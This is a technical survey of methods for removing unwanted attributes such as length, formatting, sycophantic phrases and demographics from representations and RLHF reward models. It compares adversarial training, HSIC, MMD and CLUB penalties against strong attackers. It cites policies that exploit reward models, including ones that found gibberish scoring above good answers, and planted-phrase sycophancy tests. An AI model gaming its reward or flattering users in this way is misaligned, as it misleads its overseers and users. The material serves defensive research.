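Adversarial training removed 16 to 59 percent of the attacker's advantage over guessing. The attacker and the adversary had the same architecture, so a difference in capacity can't explain the advantage that remained. A more likely cause is that the adversary lagged behind an encoder that kept changing during training, while the attacker learned from a fixed one. Race could still be predicted even from the tweets used to train the encoder. Attackers trained on 90 percent of those tweets and tested on the rest were right 58 to 64 percent of the time. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker predicted race with 59.7 percent accuracy.

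Strengthening the adversary did not always help. Increasing its hidden units from 300 to 8,000 lowered attacker accuracy for gender from 58.5 to 55.4 percent. For age, an adversary with 500 units lowered attacker accuracy to 54.3 percent, but one with 5,000 units raised it to 60.2 percent, higher than with no adversary. For race in the sentiment task, no larger adversary improved on the original. Raising λ from 1 to 5 stopped the sentiment classifier from learning anything.

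Training against five adversaries at once, each with a different random start, gave more consistent gains. Attacker accuracy fell to 54.8 percent for race in the sentiment task, 54.1 for gender and 55.7 for age. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task.

Elazar and Goldberg also made race correlate with sentiment, using an 80–20 split in each sentiment class. This is closer to the case of a reward model whose annotators favor long responses. On balanced test data, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5 percent without adversarial training, 60.6 percent with one adversary and 58.6 percent with five. Enlarging the single adversary increased the leakage, raising the attacker's accuracy to between 64 and 69 percent.

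### Whether the leakage carries over to new data

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested the gender and age attackers on other collections of text. After adversarial training, the gender attacker's accuracy was 53.7 percent on held-out tweets from the original collection. Its accuracy was 52.6 and 50.7 percent on two other Twitter samples, and no better than chance on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. The age attacker also failed on most new collections, although it reached 55.1 percent on blogs.

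Even without adversarial training, the age attacker's accuracy dropped from 67.9 percent to about 51 percent or less on every new collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these attackers had mostly learned accidental patterns in one sample. They did not retest race, so their criticism does not address the largest leaks in the table. A policy writes new responses and cannot use a pattern confined to one sample, so an attacker's success needs to be checked on fresh data from several sources.

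Later work has found leakage in other kinds of data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) predicted the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary predicted sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times in each training step and the encoder against it twice. The adversary's loss rose and leveled off, as it should when removal is working.

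A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial weight increased, but not steadily. Paul and colleagues suggest two causes: limited adversary capacity and attributes related to age in the data. Limited capacity seems unlikely to be the main cause, because a logistic regression is much simpler than their multilayer adversary. On chest X-rays, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) likewise found that only the strongest of three adversarial ensembles hid demographic information on the test set.

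### Adversaries inside reward models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, attach an adversary to the representation that the reward heads use. They draw their data from a collection in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group mostly on its own kind of prompt, so a reward model can confuse the kind of prompt with the annotator's goal. The adversary predicts the goal from the representation to make the encoder discard the kind of prompt.

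Adversarial training raised accuracy on pairs that combined one group's prompts with the other group's goal, especially when prompt and goal were strongly related in training. But when they were perfectly related, every model scored just under 55 percent on such pairs. An adversary cannot make up for combinations missing from the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train a policy on these rewards.

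*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adversary differently. Its method, CausalRM, maps the language model's last hidden vector to a 128-dimensional "causal" part and a 512-dimensional "non-causal" part. A linear head computes the reward from the causal part alone. A linear adversary uses the non-causal part to predict which response annotators preferred, and gradient reversal removes that information from the non-causal part. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and require the two together to reconstruct the original vector.

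The adversary is never trained to predict length from the input to the reward head, and no term in the loss involves length. The design could even move length into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. If annotators prefer long responses, length predicts their choices, so the adversarial term pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term then favors storing it in the causal part. Yang and colleagues prove that the true causal factors can be recovered, but they assume that the learned causal part stays the same across environments in which only the spurious features change, which the training loss does not enforce.

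CausalRM nevertheless did well in their tests. They grouped preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and computed the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN, the decorrelated reward model, and 0.13 for CausalRM without its adversary. This measure uses only averages, so the spread of rewards could still differ between groups.

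In another test, Yang and colleagues planted a stock opening phrase in 80 percent of preferred responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data and tested them with the phrase equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model.

Yang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems each policy answered correctly. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the reward model's representation.

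| Reward used for training | Two familiar benchmarks | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

With CausalRM, accuracy rose along with the predicted reward throughout training, while the other rewards led to some loss of accuracy. InfoRM collapsed largely because the policy stopped giving its final answer in the required form. In open-ended dialogue, a language model judge preferred the CausalRM policy in 54.8 percent of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 12.1 percent, with the rest tied. These results are good for the policy as a whole, but they are only indirect evidence about length, because accuracy can improve while length drifts.

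### Predicting the attribute is not the same as raising the reward

An adversary learns to predict the attribute, while a policy learns to produce responses with high reward. If h is exactly independent of the attribute within each prompt, an adversary that sees h can predict the attribute no better than it could from the prompt alone. Any reward computed from h is then also independent of the attribute within each prompt, so optimizing the policy for that reward does not change how often the attribute appears.

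Near-independence protects much less. With two equally common groups, let the best possible classifier have accuracy ½ + δ/2, and let all rewards lie within a range of width B. Then the average of exp(t·r) in one group is at most

1 + δ·(e^(tB) − 1)

times the average in the other. This bound guarantees a small shift only if δ is small compared with e^(−tB), and that requirement tightens exponentially as optimization gets stronger.

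Suppose half of all responses are short and score 0. Of the long responses, 98 percent score 0, 1 percent score +4 and 1 percent score −4. Both groups average zero, and no classifier can predict length from the reward with more than 51 percent accuracy. On 10,000 test responses, that is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the standard error is half a percentage point. But optimization multiplies the weight of each response with reward r by exp(t·r), which raises the share of long responses from 0.50 to 0.60 at t = 1 and 0.97 at t = 2. The classifier's cross-entropy loss weights each response only by how often it occurs, whereas optimization at t = 2 also multiplies the weight of a response scoring +4 by about 3,000. Clipping the rewards to lie between −1 and +1 would keep the share of long responses at 0.51 at t = 2.

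An attacker can also succeed when the policy has nothing to exploit. A linear reward head uses only one direction of h, and the attribute may lie in directions that the head gives zero weight. For a finished reward model, an attacker that predicts the attribute from the score and the prompt is therefore more informative than one that uses all of h. If developers retrain the head, information about the attribute in the rest of h matters again.

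A policy may produce responses unlike any that the adversary trained on. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes policies that found nonsense text with higher rewards than good reference answers. Training against an adversary on ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that the attribute is removed for such text.

Retraining the opponent as the policy changes can help. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the reward is a discriminator, a network that distinguishes expert responses from the policy's. With a frozen discriminator, the distance between the policy's length distribution and the experts' was 0.46 and 0.48 in two settings, on a normalized scale. With a discriminator retrained during optimization, it was 0.09 and 0.07. Retraining an attribute adversary this way would require labeling the attribute in each new batch of the policy's responses, which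 is easy for length but hard for flattery.

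## Do independence penalties deliver independence?

An independence penalty is a term in the training loss that is zero only when a score or representation is independent of the attribute. If the penalty were exactly zero within every prompt, a policy could gain nothing by changing how often the attribute appears. In practice, training only makes the penalty's estimate on batches of data small. This can remove much of the nonlinear dependence that other methods leave, but tests with strong attackers or large samples usually still find some.

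### The Hilbert–Schmidt criterion

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) sums squared covariances over a large class of witness functions. A kernel, which measures how similar two values are, makes this sum computable. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Let k be a kernel for the reward r and l a kernel for the attribute A, and let (r′, A′) and (r″, A″) belong to two other responses drawn independently. Then

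HSIC = E[k(r, r′)·l(A, A′)] + E[k(r, r′)]·E[l(A, A′)] − 2·E[k(r, r′)·l(A, A″)].

Roughly, HSIC is large when responses with similar rewards also tend to have similar attributes.

If both kernels are plain products, such as k(r, r′) = r·r′, the formula reduces to the squared covariance, which is zero in the earlier example where short and long responses score 1 and medium ones score 0. Gaussian kernels with σ = 1 give 0.014 for the same example, so they detect the dependence. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, meaning they distinguish any two different distributions. When both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero if and only if the two variables are independent.

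For n responses, the standard estimate is

(1/n²)·trace(K·H·L·H),

where K and L contain the kernel values for every pair of responses, and H = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ subtracts the averages.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and density matching

Density matching makes the distribution of a score or representation the same in every group. Some methods do this with normalizing flows, which model each group's density explicitly. A simpler way is to penalize the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference in average that any function in the kernel's class, scaled to a fixed size, can produce between two groups. Its square is

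MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ come from one group and y and y′ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier example, short and long responses both have rewards that average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. With a product kernel, the MMD is zero because it compares only the averages. With a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, MMD² is 0.094, so penalizing this MMD would push the two standard deviations closer together.

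For an attribute with two values, HSIC and MMD measure the same thing. If a share p of responses has the attribute, and l is 1 for matching attribute values and 0 otherwise, then

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)²·MMD².

The factor in front of MMD² makes HSIC small when the attribute is rare. For the same difference between the groups, HSIC is about 640 times smaller when 1 percent of responses have the attribute than when half do. An HSIC penalty is therefore weak for a rare attribute, even though a policy could make that attribute common.

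### Mutual information and the CLUB bound

Mutual information is also zero only under independence. It needs no kernel, but it is hard to compute from samples. Li and colleagues therefore use an upper bound called CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. Let h be a representation, b a label for the attribute, and q(b | h) an auxiliary network that predicts the label. Then

CLUB = E[log q(b | h)] over true pairs − E[log q(b | h)] over shuffled pairs,

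where a shuffled pair combines the representation from one example with the label from another. If h carries no information about b, shuffling makes no difference.

To see why this is an upper bound, suppose that q equals the true conditional probability p(b | h). Subtracting the mutual information I(h; b) from CLUB leaves

CLUB − I(h; b) = E_b[log p(b) − E_h[log p(b | h)]].

This difference cannot be negative, because p(b) is the average of p(b | h) over h, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

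The argument fails if the predictor is inaccurate. If h determines a balanced binary label, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, but CLUB is zero for a predictor that always answers "50 percent" and −1.1 for one that always puts 90 percent on the wrong label. A reward model trained to lower CLUB can therefore do so by making the current predictor inaccurate, without reducing the mutual information. Adversarial training has the same weakness.

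| Penalty | What an exact zero means |
|---|---|
| HSIC with product kernels | Zero covariance |
| HSIC with characteristic kernels | Independence |
| MMD between groups, characteristic kernel | The same distribution in every group |
| MMD between bins of a numerical attribute | Independence from the bin, but trends within a bin can remain |
| CLUB with an exact predictor | Independence from the label |
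| CLUB with an inaccurate predictor | No guarantee |

### What a batch can enforce

All these guarantees apply to the whole population of responses, but a training batch may contain none of the rare high rewards. In the earlier example, short responses all score 0, while 1 percent of long responses score +4, 1 percent score −4 and the rest score 0. With σ = 1, MMD² is only 0.0006. A batch with 64 long responses has a 27 percent chance of containing only scores of 0, which makes the estimated MMD² exactly zero. Yet optimization at t = 2 raises the share of long responses from 0.50 to 0.97.

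The standard HSIC estimate is also biased upwards, by an amount proportional to 1/n. In the same example, the true HSIC is 0.000075. If the rewards had the same overall distribution but were independent of length, the estimate from a batch of 128 would still average about 0.00008. An estimate that small is therefore no evidence for or against the rewards being independent of length.

Even when estimated perfectly, the penalty gives little weight to extreme rewards. A Gaussian kernel compares distributions using bounded functions, but optimization weights each response by exp(t·r), which grows without limit as r increases. In the earlier example, where a fault gives one long response in a million a score of 20, MMD² is only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², yet the fault raises the share of long responses to 0.997 at t = 1. A small penalty therefore doesn't usefully limit how far an optimizer can shift the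 attribute.

Rescaling the rewards can make an independence penalty small without removing any dependence. In the unequal-spread example, dividing every reward by ten lowers MMD² from 0.094 to 0.0006 if the bandwidth stays fixed. But training on the rescaled rewards with β also divided by ten gives the same policy as before.

The batch also determines which kind of independence the penalty can enforce. If the batch mixes responses to many prompts and the penalty ignores the prompt, the penalty can enforce at most pooled independence. In the earlier table, where long proofs and short dates scored highest, HSIC and MMD are both exactly zero, even though length determines the score within each prompt.

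### Kernelized erasure and other attackers

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at nonlinear erasure by extending linear erasure with kernels. They map each vector into a large space of nonlinear features, where they train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and a projection that removes one direction to prevent that prediction. They approximate the feature space to keep the computation manageable, then train a network to reproduce the edit on the original vectors.

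Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on gender in GloVe word vectors and BERT representations. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier could still identify gender with more than 99 percent accuracy. Kernelized erasure protected against a classifier that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover the information. They conclude that exhaustive nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

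A linear edit in feature space can fail to remove group information. Let x be −1 or +1 in one group and −3 or +3 in the other, and use the features x and x². Only x² has a different average in the two groups, so linear erasure deletes it and keeps x. An attacker can then square x and recover the group. An HSIC or MMD penalty avoids this by applying the kernel after the edit, so it measures what an attacker could compute from the edited vector.

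### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues build their method, Obliviator, on this idea. It edits fixed representations from a language model by repeating two steps:

1. A small neural encoder transforms the vectors. Its loss penalizes HSIC between its output and the attribute, and rewards HSIC between its output and the information worth keeping. That information includes the original vectors, the encoder's current input and, when available, the labels of the main task.
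2. An eigenvalue problem finds functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information worth keeping but have zero covariance with the attribute's kernel features. The values of these functions become the input to the next encoder.

The method includes the second step because HSIC combines many kinds of dependence into one number. An encoder can raise this number while discarding weak but useful signals, so the second step makes those signals more prominent before the next round.

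Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on gender in the short biographies and on race labels in tweets. After each round, they trained new classifiers for the attribute and the main task, then plotted task accuracy against attribute leakage. On representations from a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, attribute classifiers still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to about chance and had higher task accuracy than the earlier methods at every level of leakage.

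The curves depended on the data and the language model. When 80 percent of happy tweets and 20 percent of sad ones came from one group, sentiment accuracy was 57.8 percent at the point where race accuracy had fallen to 55 percent. When race and sentiment were evenly mixed, sentiment accuracy was 74.5 percent at the same race accuracy. Representations from larger language models generally lost less task information.

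### When a neural attacker fails

One of their tests shows that relying on a single kind of attacker can be misleading. Akbari and colleagues trained a deeper encoder, with four hidden layers, in one step, without the repeated refinement. Neural attackers then predicted the attribute no better than chance, but a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached about 80 percent accuracy. When they compressed the same representation with their eigenvalue step, the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine.

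So the information had been there all along, in a form the neural networks had trouble learning. This result concerns the simplified encoder, and the finished method did much better. For the main results, Akbari and colleagues trained three neural networks and seven support vector machines on each representation and reported the highest accuracy among them. They also found that by the end of erasure, a network with five hidden layers could barely fit its own training examples. This is stronger evidence than poor accuracy on new examples, because a flexible classifier can usually memorize its training data unless the groups overlap closely.

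### LEOPARD

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses density matching with a simpler edit. Its method, LEOPARD, multiplies each vector by an orthogonal projection of chosen rank and minimizes MMD² between the projected groups. With more than two groups, it sums MMD² over all pairs. The projection preserves distances within the subspace it keeps, and it cannot be inverted, so no later layer can restore the directions it removed.

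A projection may have to remove a lot of information to make the groups match. If a one-dimensional representation is −1 or +1 in one group and −3 or +3 in the other, the only projection that hides the group maps everything to zero. A nonlinear encoder could instead keep the sign and discard the magnitude. Lowering the rank of P removes more information about the attribute, but also more about everything else.

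Saillenfest and Lemberger also describe a version of their method that runs LEACE first to remove linear traces directly. This step would be unnecessary if the MMD were exactly zero, because the distributions would then have equal averages, but training only makes an estimate of the MMD small, which can leave a linear trace. Their method also ends by replacing its learned matrix with the nearest exact projection, and how much of the erasure is preserved depends on how close the two are.

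### Reconstruction plus independence

Simai and colleagues propose a method that separates the two aims of erasure. An encoder turns a representation x into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the attribute c. The loss is

mean squared reconstruction error + λ·HSIC(z, c).

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code does not need to contain it. The reconstruction term rewards the encoder for keeping everything else.

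Their main theorem says that perfect reconstruction and exact independence are together sufficient for the best possible erasure. The proof starts from an identity. If z is a function of x and is independent of c, then

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the encoder. The second is the uncertainty about x that remains when z and c are known, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero. No other code independent of the attribute can then carry more information about x. The theorem also assumes that x arises from the attribute and a second, independent factor in a way that preserves both.

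Simai and colleagues state that the theorem describes codes that meet these conditions but does not guarantee that training will find one. They also bound the loss of useful information when reconstruction is imperfect, but that bound does not limit how much of the attribute leaks when HSIC is small but nonzero.

The encoder could also lower the penalty without removing the attribute by shrinking the length, or norm, of its codes. Simai and colleagues prove that if the kernel is fixed, multiplying a code by a number close to zero drives HSIC towards zero while the mutual information stays the same. To prevent this, they scale every code to the same norm before computing HSIC and reset the kernel bandwidth for each batch.

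This fix can fail if later layers receive the original codes. When z is −1 or +1 in one group and −3 or +3 in the other, scaling makes every code −1 or +1. HSIC on the scaled codes is then zero, but the size of the original z still reveals the group. An audit should therefore test the same vectors that later layers will use.

### How much dependence remained

The method did well against several kinds of attacker. The table shows how accurately attackers predicted the attribute from erased BERT representations, alongside the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

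| Dataset and attribute | Guessing | Neural network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labeled for mentions, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labeled for sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

On the mention data, nearest-neighbor classification beat guessing by 7.2 points, while the neural network beat guessing by only 2.8. An evaluation with neural networks alone would have missed more than half of the nearest-neighbor advantage.

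Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly with a permutation test, which shuffles the attribute labels many times and checks whether the true labels give an unusually high HSIC. They ran it on 20 separate samples of each size at the 5 percent significance level, so we would expect about one rejection in 20 if the code were independent of race.

| Samples rejecting independence | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 |
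|---|---|---|---|
| Mention data, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mention data, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Sentiment data, original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sentiment data, after erasure | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes were clearly not independent of race, although a test on 1,000 examples did not detect the dependence. The dependence was much weaker than before, with HSIC on held-out data falling by a factor of at least 84 on the mention data and 67 on the sentiment data. This is a large improvement for a classifier used on typical examples, but it offers less assurance for a reward, because optimization can push a policy toward the rare cases that a test needs thousands of examples to detect.

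Random approximations of the kernel do not seem to be the main cause. To save memory, both this method and Obliviator replace the kernel with a finite set of random wave-shaped features, and two different distributions can agree on all of them. Simai and colleagues compared this approximation with the exact kernel at the same batch sizes. The difference between task accuracy and leakage changed by less than 2 points, and neither version was consistently better.

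### DIR: a mutual information penalty for reward models

DIR, the method of Li and colleagues, applies a CLUB penalty to a reward model. Its loss is

Bradley–Terry ranking loss + λ·CLUB(h; b).

Here h is the hidden vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Predicting an exact word count from hidden vectors is difficult, so for length the label b records only whether the preferred response is longer. Each training step first updates the auxiliary predictor, a small two-layer network, to keep it accurate, and then updates the reward model to lower both parts of the loss.

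The coarse label makes prediction easier but weakens the guarantee. It treats a gap of ten words like a gap of a thousand, so the score can still depend on the size of the gap. It also compares the preferred response with the rejected one instead of measuring length itself. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 66 percent of pairs, as they did in the data for ODIN. If a reward model always agreed with them by the same margin, that margin would not depend on b, but the model would still score the longer response higher in 66 percent of pairs.

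Using the difference between the two responses can also hide unequal spreads in their scores. Suppose that h is the difference in scores, and that scores average zero for both short and long responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. Long minus short has the same distribution as short minus long. If annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the margin of the preferred response has the same distribution whether that response is long or short. The penalty is therefore exactly zero, yet long responses make up 82 percent of the optimized policy's output at t = 1. A predictor that received both vectors separately could detect the unequal spreads. Li and colleagues also tried this version but got better results with the difference.

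DIR reduced the correlation between score and length modestly. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the correlation was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods Li and colleagues compared. A linear length trend still accounts for 22 percent of the variance in DIR's scores, down from 28 percent for the standard model. Part of the remaining correlation may come from harmless differences between prompts, which DIR cannot remove because it compares two responses to the same prompt.

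DIR did better on formatting. Li and colleagues added training pairs in which a response in bold or list format beat the same response in plain text. A standard reward model then preferred bold text in 89.0 percent of test pairs and lists in 92.5 percent. With DIR, these rates fell to 51.2 and 52.0 percent, close to the ideal of 50. An earlier method that penalizes only the Pearson correlation reached 50.5 and 53.0 percent, so this test shows no clear advantage from the stronger penalty. The test measures pairwise win rates, which can be balanced even when the spreads of the rewards differ. With DIR, accuracy on RewardBench rose in three of four categories and fell from 98.3 to 93.0 percent in the fourth.

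### Policies trained with DIR

Li and colleagues also trained policies on several length-debiased rewards with the PPO algorithm, making one pass through 20,000 prompts. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks for two starting models.

| Reward used for training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | 55.7% |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3% | 56.9% |
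| Fixed penalty per token | 61.4% | 56.5% |
| InfoRM | 62.8% | 55.3% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 59.3% |

DIR had the highest average for both models. About three quarters of the first model's gain came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6 to 55.9 percent. The second model's gain was spread more evenly across benchmarks.

The DIR version of the first model had a 54.3 percent win rate against the starting model on a set of difficult open-ended prompts, as scored by a language model judge. Its responses averaged 679 tokens, down from 754, so the remaining positive correlation between score and length did not make the policy more verbose. But the training run was short and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence about what would happen under much stronger optimization.

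### MMD-based causal rewards

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines an unbiased reward causally. A reward is counterfactually invariant to length if it would stay the same had the response been longer or shorter but otherwise equivalent. Such counterfactual responses are hard to obtain, but under the causal model that Wang and colleagues assume, an invariant reward must also be independent of length, so they can penalize dependence on length instead. They note that independence does not guarantee invariance.

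Their method sorts responses into bins by attribute and adds the sum of the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins to the ranking loss. This penalizes differences in reward between bins, but not dependence on the attribute within a bin. Suppose one bin contains responses of 100 and 200 words, another contains responses of 300 and 400 words, and in each bin the shorter response gets a reward of 0 and the longer gets 1. The two reward distributions match exactly, so the penalty is zero, but reward and length still have a correlation of 0.45.

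The method's unconditional version compares all responses across bins, while its conditional version does so separately for preferred and rejected responses. The conditional version therefore lets long responses score higher overall if annotators prefer them more often.

To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues placed the phrase "Yes, you are right" before the preferred response in 80 percent of training pairs and before the rejected one in the rest. They trained policies and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7 percent of prompts. This fell to 62.6 percent with the unconditional penalty and 19.8 percent with the conditional one. The penalties clearly helped, but these numbers do not measure independence. A reward exactly independent of the phrase would leave the phrase as common as it was in the starting policy's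 responses, and that policy had already learned to use it.

For length, reward models ranked 50 responses to each prompt, and stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. Policies trained with either version also achieved better combinations of win rate and length than policies trained on an ordinary reward with an explicit length penalty.

### Does matching distributions constrain the reward too much?

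Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty matches the distributions of rewards across bins of the unwanted attribute. Li and colleagues object that the penalty is too strict and could give similar scores to groups of responses that really differ. They describe it as matching the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, which would defeat the purpose of a reward model but is not what the penalty does. The objection still applies when the attribute is related to quality. If long answers are better on average, giving every length the same distribution of rewards removes some of the reward for being better.

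An experiment by Wang and colleagues on product, restaurant and film reviews offers some evidence on this. They filtered each training set so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. A policy trained on such data may learn to call any review that mentions food positive. They measured this tendency with a bias score, where zero means no bias. The table shows the absolute value of this score, averaged over three concepts per dataset. The numbers in parentheses are accuracy on reviews that mention the concept.

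| Reviews | Ordinary reward | Unconditional MMD | Conditional MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 (70.1%) | 3.8 (97.7%) | 0.6 (98.6%) |
| IMDB | 18.2 (73.9%) | 11.7 (88.0%) | 6.2 (57.6%) |
| Amazon shoes | 9.9 (67.0%) | 2.3 (65.3%) | 1.8 (82.4%) |

Both versions reduced the bias on all three datasets and raised accuracy in most cases. But on IMDB, the conditional version reduced bias the most and lost 16 points of accuracy, while the unconditional version gained 14. The loss fits the concern that a penalty can remove useful information along with the bias. The conditional version was the most accurate on the other two datasets, so the loss is not a general result. Wang and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work.

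## What does full independence cost, and is it the right target?

Full independence reduces accuracy whenever the attribute is related to the outcome the score should predict. If long answers really are correct more often, a reward that is independent of length has to underrate some correct long answers or overrate some incorrect short ones. Requiring independence only among answers of equal quality avoids this loss, but it needs a trustworthy measure of quality.

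### Marginal and class-conditional independence

Let h be a representation, A the attribute and Y the true outcome, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Marginal independence means that h has the same distribution at every value of A. Class-conditional independence requires this separately among correct and among incorrect responses:

P(h | Y = y, A = a) = P(h | Y = y) for every y and a.

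Each condition implies a standard fairness criterion for yes-or-no decisions. Let the decision be f(h), where f doesn't use A directly. Under marginal independence,

P(f(h) = 1 | A = a) = P(f(h) = 1),

so every group gets a "yes" equally often. This is demographic parity. Under class-conditional independence,

P(f(h) = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(f(h) = 1 | Y = y).

This condition, called equalized odds, means that the groups have equal true-positive rates (y = 1) and equal false-positive rates (y = 0).

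The two kinds of independence conflict when the groups have different base rates. Write π_a for P(Y = 1 | A = a). Each group's distribution is a mixture,

P(h | A = a) = π_a·P(h | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a)·P(h | Y = 0, A = a).

If both conditions hold, subtracting one group's mixture from the other's leaves

(π₁ − π₀)·(P(h | Y = 1) − P(h | Y = 0)) = 0.

So either the base rates are equal or h carries no information about the outcome. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend this to approximate fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate can be at most

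(ε + ρ) / |π₀ − π₁|,

where ε is the gap in "yes" rates and ρ is the larger of the gaps in true- and false-positive rates. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, a classifier with a 90 percent true-positive rate and a 10 percent false-positive rate must have gaps that add up to at least 0.16. Smola and Smola also trained three kinds of fair encoder on three datasets, and most of the results fell well short of this limit, so the encoders gave up more information than the theorem requires.

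### The minimum error under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier with demographic parity satisfies

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups. The proof is short. If a classifier says "yes" to a share q of a group whose true rate is π, it must be wrong about at least |q − π| of that group. Parity makes q the same in both groups, and |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| is never less than |π₀ − π₁|.

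In the Adult dataset, 11 percent of women and 30 percent of men have a high income, so if a classifier predicts a high income at the same rate for both groups, its two error rates must add up to at least 19 percentage points. If it predicts a high income for 11 percent of each group, it will be wrong about at least 19 percent of the men, and if it does so for 30 percent of each, it will be wrong about at least 19 percent of the women. The overall error can still look small if the errors fall on a small group. In a group that made up 5 percent of the data, they could add less than one percentage point to the overall error.

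Equalized odds sets no such minimum, because a perfect classifier has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in every group. A perfect classifier also satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity as another alternative to demographic parity.

### Independence on five tabular datasets and chest X-rays

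*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* tests both kinds of independence in 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and 60 runs on chest X-rays. For the tabular data, the researchers used normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn one probability distribution into another and keep track of the probabilities. The fair version estimates a distribution for each group and trains the flows until the transformed distributions match. Because the probabilities are explicit, the researchers could also calculate the highest balanced accuracy any classifier could achieve when identifying the group, assuming the estimated distributions are right. On the Adult dataset, this limit was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

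The table shows results after the researchers removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. Each cell lists three values, in order: ordinary training, marginal independence, and class-conditional independence. AUC measures how well the model predicts the outcome, and the last column shows how much true- and false-positive rates differ between the groups.

| Dataset | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
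|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census (occupation) | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit (default) | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
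| X-rays, edema | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

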